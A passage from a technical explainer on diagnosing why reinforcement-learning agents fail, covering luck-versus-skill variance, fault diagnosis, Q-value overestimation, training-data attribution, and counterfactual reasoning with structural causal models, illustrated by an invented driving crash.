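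These agents choose their actions at random from a distribution, while the software they work on mostly responds the same way each time. In a deterministic environment, a drop in prefix value equals the negative advantage of the action the agent took, so it marks a choice worse than the agent's usual one. A trained DQN in random traffic, by contrast, always makes the same choice in a given state, so a drop in prefix value marks bad luck.

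For the main agent, Shen and colleagues built curves for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts each. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss, and in the other 30 the loss was more gradual. The largest drop typically came 28 percent of the way through the run. They also marked a point of no return, from which the upper confidence bound on the chance of success stayed below 0.15. This is a weaker claim than calling the point a dead end, because it concerns only this agent's chances. They labelled tasks that the agent solved at most one time in eight "doomed", because there was little success to lose.

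Four language models were then asked to read each run and name the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and the two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A plausible explanation of where a run went wrong is therefore weak evidence without restarts. Even with restarts, the full procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28 percent of the time in simulations based on the measured curves. The point of no return is more dependable because the procedure certifies it with a confidence bound instead of choosing the largest of several noisy drops.

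Instead of explaining one failure, an explainer can ask how much of the variation between runs comes from the environment. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured this for a small language-model agent that handled customer requests with unreliable tools. Let $\omega$ stand for all the random events in the environment, such as which tool calls fail. The variance of the reward $R$ splits into

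$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid \omega)\big]$$

and the luck share is the first term divided by the total. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight sets of tool faults and ran the agent eight times under each. The luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 afterwards. He had chosen the fault rates so that luck would matter, so the figures say little about other systems.

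Sakib warns that the remainder includes the interaction between the agent's behaviour and the faults it meets, so it is not pure skill. This interaction can be large. In the invented episode, if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between KEEP and BRAKE, the variance of the crash score is 0.1275. Traffic alone accounts for 49 percent of that variance, and BRAKE's lower average risk accounts for 2 percent. The remaining 49 percent is interaction, because KEEP is the wrong action when the neighbour cuts in and BRAKE is the wrong action when the follower is slow.

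A trained DQN with a fixed starting state always behaves the same way under the same $\omega$, so its luck share is 1 whenever its results vary. Like the advantages, the luck share is informative about the policy only when another policy is included for comparison.

### Was it a fault or a rare event?

A failure can also come from a fault in the system rather than from a poor choice or bad luck. For example, a broken actuator may leave the car at full speed after the agent chooses BRAKE. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the search for such causes as a separate problem, RL diagnosis.

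The diagnosis program receives the policy, a simulator of normal operation, the recorded observations and a threshold $T$. A consistency function gives a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the observations are if the agent followed its policy and every action worked normally. A diagnosis problem arises when this number is $T$ or lower, and a solution identifies the actions that malfunctioned. A weak fault model describes only how actions normally behave, which lets the program identify the abnormal ones. A strong fault model also describes how each fault behaves, for example that a faulty BRAKE has the effect of KEEP, so the program can explain how the fault led to the failure.

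If the environment and policy are deterministic and the record is complete, one mismatch between the simulator's prediction and the next state is enough to identify a faulty action. Faulty actions are harder to identify if outcomes are random, if a fault comes and goes, or if states are missing from the record.

Natan and colleagues provide a benchmark but no diagnosis algorithm. The benchmark covers seven standard environments, including the Atari games Pong and Breakout. In each run, a fault has a set probability at each step of replacing the policy's chosen action with another. Each environment has ten kinds of fault, except the simplest, which has three. The benchmark doesn't yet test a DQN in a random environment. Only MountainCar uses a DQN, and it is deterministic, while the three random environments use other learning algorithms.

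In a random environment, a low likelihood is poor evidence of a fault, because any particular long sequence of outcomes is improbable. If KEEP crashes one time in five, even the most likely sequence of 100 outcomes, no crashes, has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. A fixed threshold on this probability would flag every record of that length. The explainer can instead set the threshold by running the simulator without faults and finding how low the likelihood normally falls. If the threshold then flags 1 percent of normal runs, and 1 percent of all runs have a fault, about half of the flags will be false even if the test catches every fault.

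Observations are evidence of a fault to the extent that the fault explains them better than normal operation does. Suppose one car in 100 has a fault that makes BRAKE act like KEEP. The agent chooses BRAKE and crashes. The crash had a probability of 0.1 without the fault and 0.2 with it, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a fault rises only from 1 to 2 percent. If the same car chooses BRAKE 100 times and crashes 20 times, twice as often as expected without the fault, the probability reaches about 46 percent. But a speed record that shows no slowing after a single BRAKE command would be nearly conclusive evidence of the fault. To tell a fault from a rare event, the explainer should rely much more on what the action directly controls than on whether the episode ended badly.

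The simulator can also be wrong. If real drivers cut in more often than simulated ones, normal operation will look inconsistent even though every action worked.

### When the values themselves are wrong

All the calculations above used correct values. If an explainer reads Q-values from a DQN and uses the largest as $V$, the luck term becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The network is trained to reduce this same error, which mixes bad luck with mistakes in the estimates. If the network had estimated the value of KEEP at +1 instead of −0.5, the bad luck in the crash would seem to be 9.5 instead of 8.

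The maximum in the training target makes DQNs overestimate action values, and the invented episode can show by how much. Suppose the estimates for KEEP and BRAKE are each 1 too high or 1 too low, independently and with equal probability. KEEP then appears to be worth 0.5 or −1.5, and BRAKE 0 or −2. The larger estimate is 0.5 in two of the four cases, 0 in one and −1.5 in one, an average of −0.125. The true maximum is −0.5, so the larger estimate is too high by 0.375 on average, even though the estimate for each action is right on average. BRAKE also looks better than KEEP in one of the four cases.

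van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the source of the errors doesn't matter. If $m$ actions have the same true value, and their estimates have errors that sum to zero and a mean squared error of $C$, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. In a typical case, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or one third for two actions and two thirds for five. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound for a simple problem with random rewards and finds that the bias grows with their variance. Unpredictable traffic should therefore make it worse.

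Overestimating every action's value equally would not change the agent's choices, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that errors differ between states and actions. On six Atari games, they compared the DQN's estimates with the returns it actually obtained. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly, and in the two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell as the overestimation began. Their remedy was Double DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* trains two sets of Q-values, each evaluating the actions the other selects. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and produced better results on 47 of 57 games.

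An explainer can make the same comparison between returns and Q-values over many episodes, including successful ones. Luck averages out over many episodes, so if returns still fall short of the Q-values on average, the agent's estimates are too high.

### Tracing a preference to past failures

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) use training records to find out why an agent values one action above another. Their driving agent stores its Q-values in a table instead of a neural network. It learned in CARLA, a driving simulator, where its final task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The method requires the complete training log, so it needs much more than black-box access.

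A "bad experience" is a logged update in which something went wrong, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield. Because the log also contains the size of every update, Irfan and colleagues could repeat the learning exactly under three conditions. FULL keeps every update, SKIP leaves out the bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties. They tested the resulting policies from 40 starting positions.

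| Training stage | FULL reached the goal | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three other stages, the policies differed by at most two starts. Keeping the bad experiences but removing their penalties did at least as much damage as leaving the experiences out, which suggests that the penalties were what deterred the agent.

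The researchers also explained single decisions. Shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed, they found a state where FULL would have acted differently, and searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that explained FULL's preference. In 46 of the 47 decisions they examined, changing a small group of these experiences made FULL choose the failing policy's action, and in 25 a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice. For 26 decisions, there were also ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, and removing them changed 6 of those decisions.

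In one case, FULL braked and steered left instead of driving straight with the throttle on. In training episode 435, driving straight from this state had taken the car off the road, which lowered that action's value from 41.65 to 32.53. FULL preferred braking by 6.14 with this experience in the log, but preferred driving straight by 1.49 without it. When the experience was kept but its penalty was removed, FULL preferred braking by only 0.48, so the penalty accounted for 5.66 of the 6.14.

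To see whether such preferences affect driving, the researchers let a failing policy drive up to the decision and then gave control to FULL. FULL reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid cases. In the other six, it took over one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover. Once the researchers had removed the relevant experiences, it reached the goal in none of the cases.

Many of the agent's choices were close. The median gap between its two best actions on the full task was 0.009, so a small change to the log could easily reverse them. The researchers also trained each stage only once and did not check whether removing equally many ordinary experiences would harm performance as much as SKIP did. Tracing a record's influence is harder in a DQN because its states and actions share the same weights. Removing one record can change values everywhere, so its influence is estimated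 approximately rather than found by exact replay, as it is with a table.

Even a correct trace does not rule out chance, because it shows which experience produced a preference but not whether that experience was typical. The agent's seven coarse features can make different situations look the same. If driving straight usually works in this state and episode 435 was an exception, the agent learned to avoid a good action because of one unlucky outcome.

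## What does "would have avoided the failure" mean when outcomes are random?

After the crash in the invented episode, a developer may say that braking would have avoided it. The developer could base this on crash rates, which are 10 percent for agents that brake in this state and 20 percent for agents that keep their speed. But the developer may mean this particular drive, in which one neighbour cut in and one follower was behind. The crash rates average over many drives, and in most of them nobody cut in.

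An interventional question is about what happens when agents in a given state take a given action. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in an episode that is already over, given what we know about it. The answers can be very different. For example, KEEP leads to a crash with probability 0.2 in general, but with certainty on a drive where the neighbour cut in.

An explainer can answer the interventional question by rerunning the scene with fresh random draws. To answer the counterfactual question, it has to keep whatever the episode revealed about the traffic and infer the rest.

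### Infer, change, recompute

A structural causal model (SCM) makes the counterfactual question precise. It writes each variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise variable. For a Markov decision process with policy $\pi$, the equations are

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t)$$

The noise $U_t$ contains all the environment's randomness. Once its value is fixed, the state and action determine the next state. To intervene, we replace the policy's action with one we choose and leave $f$ and the noise unchanged.

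In the invented episode, let $U_N$ and $U_F$ be two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The neighbour cuts in if $U_N < 0.2$, and the follower is slow if $U_F < 0.1$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided counterfactual reasoning into three steps, which he called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise. The ego agent kept its speed and crashed, so $U_N$ was below 0.2. The crash reveals nothing about $U_F$, because nobody braked in front of the follower.
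2. Change the action from KEEP to BRAKE, with the inferred noise left in place.
3. Recompute the outcome. The car now crashes only if $U_F < 0.1$, so braking avoids the crash with probability 0.9.

The follower was either slow or quick on that drive, and the 0.9 reflects our uncertainty about which. If footage showed the follower's driver looking at a phone, the answer would move closer to 0.

In *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020) apply the same three steps to a whole policy. They infer the noise from episodes recorded under one policy and then recompute those episodes under another.

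Braking also succeeds 90 percent of the time in general, so the interventional and counterfactual answers agree here, but only because the two drivers behave independently. Suppose instead that on a fifth of drives both drivers are dazzled by a low sun, which the agent's sensors don't register. On those drives, the neighbour cuts in with probability 0.6 and the follower is slow with probability 0.3. On the others, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. The overall rates are still 0.2 and 0.1, and the Q-values do not change. But a cut-in now raises the probability of low sun from 0.2 to 0.6. The follower was therefore slow with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$, and braking would have avoided this crash with probability 0.8.

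### Crash rates leave the answer open

The two crash rates are not enough to choose between 0.9 and 0.8, or to rule out more extreme answers, because they do not show how often KEEP and BRAKE would both crash on the same drive.

| How the crashes overlap | Braking avoids the crash, after KEEP crashed | Braking causes a crash, after KEEP was safe | Crash rate of BRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent drivers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
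| low sun affects both | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| BRAKE crashes only where KEEP does | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| BRAKE never crashes where KEEP does | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

With more than two outcomes, the counterfactual can differ completely between models with the same probabilities. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes. The action taken produces them with probabilities $p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2)$, and the alternative action with probabilities $p' = (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$. Outcome 2 occurred, and the counterfactual is the outcome that the alternative action would have produced instead.

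A simple SCM divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals whose lengths equal the outcomes' probabilities, draws a random number $U$ and returns the outcome whose interval contains it. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 occupies 0.25 to 0.5, so $U$ was in that range when outcome 2 was observed. Under $p'$, outcome 1 has no interval, outcome 2 occupies 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 occupies 0.25 to 0.5, so the counterfactual outcome is certainly 3.

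If the intervals are instead placed in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 2 has the same interval under $p$ as before, but the range from 0.25 to 0.75 under $p'$ belongs to outcome 4, so the counterfactual outcome is certainly 4. Both models reproduce $p$ and $p'$ exactly.

More data would not help, even from experiments that try both actions many times, because no trial shows what both actions would have done under the same value of the noise. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual results, averaged over all observed episodes, equal the interventional result. A model can therefore predict every average correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened in each crash. In the table, the probability that BRAKE would also have failed when KEEP crashed is 1 minus the first figure. Weighting that probability by 0.2 and the second figure by 0.8 gives a crash rate of 0.1 in every row.

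### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Outcome 3 is a strange answer in the four-outcome example. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so why should the result change from 2 to 3? Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, the counterfactual outcome cannot be a different outcome $j$ when

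$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \geq \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

In other words, the result can change to $j$ only if the alternative action raises the probability of $j$ relative to that of $i$. In the example, the ratios $p'/p$ are 0 for outcome 1, 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the counterfactual outcome must be 2 or 4.

To get probabilities for 2 and 4, Oberst and Sontag propose an SCM called the Gumbel-max model. It draws an independent number $g_j$ for each outcome $j$ from a standard Gumbel distribution and returns the outcome with the largest value of $\log p_j + g_j$. Each $g_j$ can be computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a separate uniform random number $u$. The model returns outcome $j$ with probability $p_j$. For the counterfactual, the Gumbel numbers stay fixed and $p'$ replaces $p$.

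The calculation is easier to follow as a race between outcomes. Let $E_j = e^{-g_j}$, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The outcome with the largest $\log p_j + g_j$ also has the smallest $E_j/p_j$, so we can treat $E_j/p_j$ as outcome $j$'s finishing time, and the earliest finisher wins.

Outcome 2 won under $p$, at some time $m$, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Outcome 4 finished later, at $m + X$, where $X$ is exponential with rate 0.2. Under $p'$, outcome 2 still finishes at $m$ because its probability has not changed. The probability of outcome 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so its time shrinks to $0.4(m + X)$. It overtakes outcome 2 if $X < 1.5m$. Outcome 3 becomes slower than before and outcome 1 never finishes, so outcome 2 keeps its win with probability

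$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-0.2 \times 1.5m}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-0.3m}\right] = \frac{1}{1.3} \approx 0.77$$

Outcome 4 has the remaining probability of 0.23. For larger problems, an explainer can sample Gumbel numbers that agree with the observed outcome and count the outcomes they produce under $p'$.

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other SCM with the same probabilities. The argument for the model is that its answers seem reasonable, but they depend on a condition, stability, that traffic can violate. Oberst and Sontag prove that, for two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which here means that the action with the lower crash rate never causes a crash that the other would have avoided. In the invented episode, BRAKE has the lower crash rate but causes such a crash on the 8 percent of drives where the neighbour stays in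 lane and the follower is slow.

If the explainer labels outcomes only as "crash" or "no crash", the Gumbel-max model gives a probability of 0.5 that braking would have avoided the accident, instead of 0.9. If it counts crashes into the neighbour and crashes with the follower as separate outcomes, the probability rises to about 0.83, although the traffic is the same. The explainer recovers 0.9 only by modelling the two drivers with separate noise. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses such a model for several agents acting jointly, with separate Gumbel noise for each agent's action.

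### A policy that looked better than it was

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

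The researchers generated 1,000 patient records with a good treatment policy that used every patient variable, and made it choose a different action at random 5 percent of the time. They then hid glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated transition probabilities from the remaining data, and computed the optimal policy under those estimates.

Two standard evaluation methods, reweighting the recorded outcomes and simulating patients from the estimated model, rated the new policy above the old one. But the new policy did worse than the old one on new patients from the true simulator. The average over Gumbel-max counterfactuals overestimated the new policy as much as the simulations from the estimated model did, because both used the same transition probabilities.

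The counterfactuals were more useful for examining individual patients. Oberst and Sontag drew five alternative histories for each patient. In 10 percent of the records, the patient died but the model predicted that they would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one such patient, whom they examined in detail, all five histories matched the real one until the treatments diverged, and all ended in a quick discharge once treatment stopped. But the patient's full chart showed dangerously low glucose at the time. The model had no glucose data, and because glucose problems are rare, it had learned that patients whose other three vital signs are normal usually go home when treatment stops.

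In this case, the claim that the patient would have lived was false. The error was in the estimated transition probabilities, so any SCM built on them would contain it. Reviewers could catch it only because the chart contained a variable that the model lacked. The experiment shows how counterfactuals can direct an expert to suspicious cases, but not how often an expert would spot the flaw, or whether Gumbel-max histories work better for this than those of another SCM.

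### Searching for the best alternative sequence

Avoiding a failure in a longer episode may require changing several actions. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the alternative actions with the highest expected reward that differ from the recorded ones in at most $k$ places. Their method requires the recorded episode and the environment's transition probabilities, but not the agent's Q-values.

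They first use the Gumbel-max model to compute the counterfactual transition probabilities $P_\tau$ at each step of the episode $\tau$. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. At each step, the search compares keeping the recorded action $\bar a$ with spending one change on another action:

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\left\{ R(s,\bar a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,\bar a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq \bar a}\Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big] \right\}$$

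Working backwards from the final step finds the best solution in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The solution is a policy rather than a fixed sequence of changes, because the remaining randomness can lead the imagined episode to different states, and the best next change depends on the state.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to the records of 73 patients in cognitive behavioural therapy. The action was the topic of each weekly session, and the state was the severity of the patient's depression. With three session topics changed, the predicted improvement exceeded 3 percent for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient, the model predicted a 9.5 percent improvement if some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on a patient's thoughts, had covered behavioural activation instead. A clinical psychologist found this sensible, since restructuring is hard to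 apply when depression is severe. But nobody can check whether that patient would have improved, and Tsirtsis and colleagues stress that the usefulness of their explanations depends on the chosen SCM.

These searches also judge actions with hindsight. In the invented episode, once the cut-in is known, KEEP is worth −8.5 and BRAKE is worth −1. The method would therefore recommend braking, even though KEEP had the higher expected reward beforehand. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy can produce actions that look poor in retrospect.

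*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the search to continuous states, such as speeds and distances. It assumes a bijective SCM, in which each next state could have come from only one value of the noise. The noise can then be calculated exactly from the recorded transition, so every change of action has a single definite result. For example, if a car holding its speed would be travelling at 25 m/s after one second without noise, but is measured at 24.2 m/s, the noise is −0.8 m/s. If braking would have brought the car to 20 m/s without noise, the counterfactual speed is 19.2 m/s.

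This removes the uncertainty by assumption. If the same disturbance acted in the opposite direction on a braking car, the answer would be 20.8. If the noise is symmetric around zero, both models predict the same distribution of speeds, so we can't tell from data which is right. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez note that bijective models with several noise variables generally don't have unique counterfactuals. For their experiments, they use a narrower class in which each state variable has its own noise, and they prove that the transition distributions determine the counterfactuals within this class.

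The continuous problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their search, based on the A* algorithm, explores the most promising partial sequences first and still guarantees the best answer. With 12 steps and three changes, it took about as much work as checking 7,400 sequences out of more than 3 million possible. On the hospital records of 15,992 sepsis patients, the median predicted improvement in an organ-failure score was 5 percent, and for 176 patients it was at least 15 percent. The researchers suggest that experts review those 176 cases, which is a more modest use of the results than telling a doctor that another dose would have helped.

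### When the imagined episode drifts away

The further an imagined episode departs from the recorded one, the less evidence the record provides about it. If the ego car had braked ten seconds before the crash, it might now be 50 metres further back among different cars, whose behaviour the recording didn't capture. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) show in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the recorded episode can then lose all influence on the result. The calculation still produces an alternative history, but its probabilities are interventional, so they describe what tends to happen in general rather than what would have happened on that particular drive.

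In the Gumbel-max model, this happens at any step where the imagined state and action lead only to next states that the recorded state and action could not have produced. Each possible next state has its own Gumbel number, and the record gives no information about the numbers for next states that were impossible at the recorded step.

Kazemi and colleagues measure the record's influence on an alternative by comparing the counterfactual distribution with the interventional one, and they search only alternatives that the record still influences. Stricter limits exclude some of the best alternatives, but in their experiments near-optimal ones often remained. For a crash, this favours changes shortly before it. An explainer who proposes a much earlier change should present it as advice about such situations in general.

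### Bounds over every compatible model

An explainer can report the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible SCM gives, instead of choosing one SCM. In the invented episode, the crash rates alone limit the probability that braking would have avoided the crash to between 0.5 and 1. In the four-outcome example, the range for outcome 2 is 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) narrows these ranges by assuming counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the outcome that occurred must not be less likely in the counterfactual than it is in general, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't must not be more likely. The Gumbel-max model can break the second requirement. In one of the paper's examples, it raises the probability of such an outcome from 0.6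 to 0.65.

With both assumptions, the range for outcome 2 is from 0.5 to 1. The range for braking is from 0.5 to 0.9, so the true value for independent drivers is just inside it. (The Gumbel-max model gave exactly 0.5 for the two outcomes because it satisfies stability for every outcome that could have occurred, whereas these bounds impose it only for the one that did.)

Earlier methods found such bounds by solving an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally and colleagues derive direct formulas, which ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case reward within the bounds. In a version of Frozen Lake, a small game about crossing ice with holes, this policy's average worst-case reward was 37.3, compared with 2.56 for a policy based on the Gumbel-max model.

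That comparison favours the robust policy, which they had optimised for the worst case. When they instead sampled models from within the bounds, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average in one sepsis case, though neither policy reliably improved on the original treatment. The ranges are also wide where they matter most, in environments where actions often go wrong. In a grid world of this kind, their average width was 0.65 without the assumptions and 0.55 with them, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 in a more predictable version.

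These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are exact. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from data. The method replaces each probability with a confidence interval and searches for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen threshold under every model consistent with those intervals.

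In one grid-world episode that ended in a fire, a single change avoided the fire on most imagined paths, but none of the paths reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 percent of them reached it. The number of "mistakes" in an episode therefore depends on what the person asking counts as a good result.

The Gumbel-max model often suggested fewer changes than the robust method. This is partly by definition, since a plan that has to work under the worst model will usually need at least as many changes as one that has to work under a single model. The robust method's guarantee concerns expected reward, so a robust alternative might still have failed in the episode at hand. The method also needs a finite list of states and a lot of data. The main experiments used 100,000 simulated episodes for each environment.

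### What a random seed settles

A simulator is an SCM whose random numbers come from a seeded generator, so the same seed, starting state and actions always produce the same episode. Tests with replayed conditions, such as ACTER's, rely on this when they change the ego agent's actions and keep the original stochastic configuration. In the invented episode, the explainer could look up whether the follower was slow, and the answer would be a plain yes or no.

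Rerunning a simulated crash with the same random numbers but different actions shows what the simulator would have done, provided that each number still controls the same event. Saving the seed doesn't ensure that. Suppose a program draws 0.15 for the neighbour, who cuts in because the number is below 0.2, and then 0.60 for the follower, who reacts quickly because the number is not below 0.1. Braking avoids the crash. A second program is the same, except that braking also draws a number for tyre grip. The tyres now get 0.60 and the follower gets the next number, 0.04, so the follower reacts slowly and braking fails. The programs give different results even though they have the same seed and the same crash rates. A separate random stream for each driver would prevent this.

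Even with separate random streams, the replayed outcome depends on how the code maps a random number to an outcome. The two interval orders in the four-outcome example could come from two versions of the same sampling function. A programmer who reordered the list of outcomes would leave every probability unchanged but switch the replayed outcome from 3 to 4. The problem is smaller in highway-env, whose standard driving rules draw no random numbers after an episode starts.

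A crash on a real road has no seed. A developer who reconstructs it in a simulator can try seeds until one reproduces the recorded cut-in and collision, then replay that seed with BRAKE, which again gives a yes or no answer. But many seeds reproduce the recording, and in the invented episode the follower is slow in one tenth of them. To recover the probability of 0.9, the developer has to replay many matching seeds with BRAKE and report the share in which braking avoids the collision.

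## How should the other agents behave in the imagined alternative?

Replaying a crash with a different ego action requires an assumption about how the other road users behave. If the ego car brakes in the replay, the car behind it can either drive exactly as it did in the recording or respond to the braking. The claim that braking would have avoided the crash may be true under one assumption and false under the other.

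### The same braking, harmful or safe

Suppose a follower drives 20 metres behind the ego car and both hold 30 m/s in the recording. The explainer has to determine whether the ego car could have braked at 5 m/s² for 2 seconds and then held 20 m/s without being hit from behind.

Under log replay, the follower keeps to its recorded path. In the first 2 seconds it covers 60 metres and the braking ego car covers 50, so the gap shrinks to 10 metres. The follower closes that gap at 10 m/s and hits the ego car 3 seconds after the braking began.

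Now suppose the follower reacts after 1 second and brakes equally hard for 2 seconds. Three seconds after the ego car began to brake, the follower has covered 80 metres and the ego car 70. Both are now driving at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart. With a reaction delay of $d$ seconds, the final gap is $20 - 10d$ metres, so any follower who reacts in less than 2 seconds avoids the collision.

The explainer can also sample a new following driver for each run. If 90 percent of these drivers react after 1 second and the rest after 2.5 seconds, braking leads to a collision in 10 percent of runs.

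| Assumption about the follower | Question it answers | Result of braking |
|---|---|---|
| log replay | What if the ego car had braked and nobody had responded? | collision after 3 seconds |
| same policy and noise, reactions allowed | What would this driver have done? | 10-metre gap if this driver's delay is 1 second, collision if it is 2.5 seconds |
| freshly sampled behaviour | How does braking usually turn out here? | collision in 10 percent of runs |

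To explain a particular failure, the explainer needs the answer for this driver. In a simulator, the explainer can get it by reusing the original random numbers. A recording of a real road doesn't show the follower's delay, so the explainer has to use the general figure of 10 percent.

If the stochastic configuration includes the other cars' movements, repeating "the same conditions" amounts to log replay. If it includes only the noise behind those movements, the same drivers can still react. A validity score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which configuration was used.

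Log replay can also make an action look too safe. For example, the follower may have braked hard in the recording because it saw the ego car crash. In a replay where the ego car doesn't crash, the follower still brakes and leaves extra room. Log replay also leaves out new hazards, such as a neighbour who cuts in because the ego car has slowed down. A search for alternative actions under log replay may therefore reject actions that rely on ordinary reactions and accept actions that rely on reactions to a crash that no longer happens.

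These errors take time to develop. In the braking example, log replay and the reactive simulation are identical for the first second because the follower has not yet reacted. Log replay is therefore reasonable for a change made a fraction of a second before the crash, but not for one made ten seconds earlier. Reactive simulation, however, depends on the driver model. If every simulated follower reacts within 1 second, this braking always looks safe, although a distracted driver would hit the ego car.

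### Effects that pass through another agent

An action can work because of its direct effect or because of how other agents respond to it. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure the part of an action's effect that comes through other agents' responses. In their example, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The AI recommended treatment C, and the patient did badly. Recommending treatment E might have led to a better result, but perhaps only because the clinician would have overridden it. In that case, the better result would not show that E was the better treatment.

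The agent-specific effect compares three versions of the episode:

- the alternative, where the AI recommends E and everyone responds;
- the episode as recorded, with C;
- a mixed version, where the AI's actions are as recorded but the clinician acts as in the alternative.

The effect that passes through the clinician is the outcome of the mixed version minus the recorded outcome. All three versions use the same noise, which the method infers from the record with a structural causal model.

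The same calculation works for the follower. In the mixed version, the ego car holds 30 m/s while the follower brakes as if the ego car had braked. After 3 seconds the gap is 30 metres instead of the recorded 20, so the follower-specific effect of braking is +10 metres.

An older measure, the path-specific effect, compares only two versions. The clinician sees recommendation E, but the AI's later actions stay as recorded, so the clinician responds to an AI that never adapts. The measure also blocks the direct effect of E on the patient. If a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical, treatment E could change when the clinician takes over. The path-specific effect is still always zero, because the patient's condition never changes in the calculation. If the calculation lets E affect the patient, it can give a positive effect even for a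 clinician who never overrides anything. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors because it takes the clinician's actions from a version where the AI and the patient also respond.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this on a two-agent version of the sepsis simulator from Oberst and Sontag's experiment. They computed both agents' policies by policy iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, so neither agent was a DQN. They trained the AI on a model that overestimated the benefit of antibiotics and underestimated that of vasopressors, which gave the clinician reasons to override it. A trust parameter set how readily the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations.

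For each level of trust, they searched 100 failed treatments for single changes of action that would have made success at least 80 percent likely, and found 9,197 in total. At a trust level of 0.6, the effect through the clinician exceeded 0.75 for nearly 40 percent of the changes to the AI's actions. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect could still be positive in that case.

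To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and a larger noise value never gives an earlier outcome. This is the interval model from the four-outcome example, where the answer depended on the order. In a test with six agents moving through a network, where the researchers knew the true model, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. The sepsis results were less sensitive to the order, and five other randomly chosen orders gave similar patterns.

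### Dividing the whole effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) show in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that the effect of an action is not always the sum of its effect when nobody responds and the effect that passes through the responses. The braking example shows why, if we treat the whole braking manoeuvre as one action.

| Ego car | Follower | Gap after 3 seconds | Collision |
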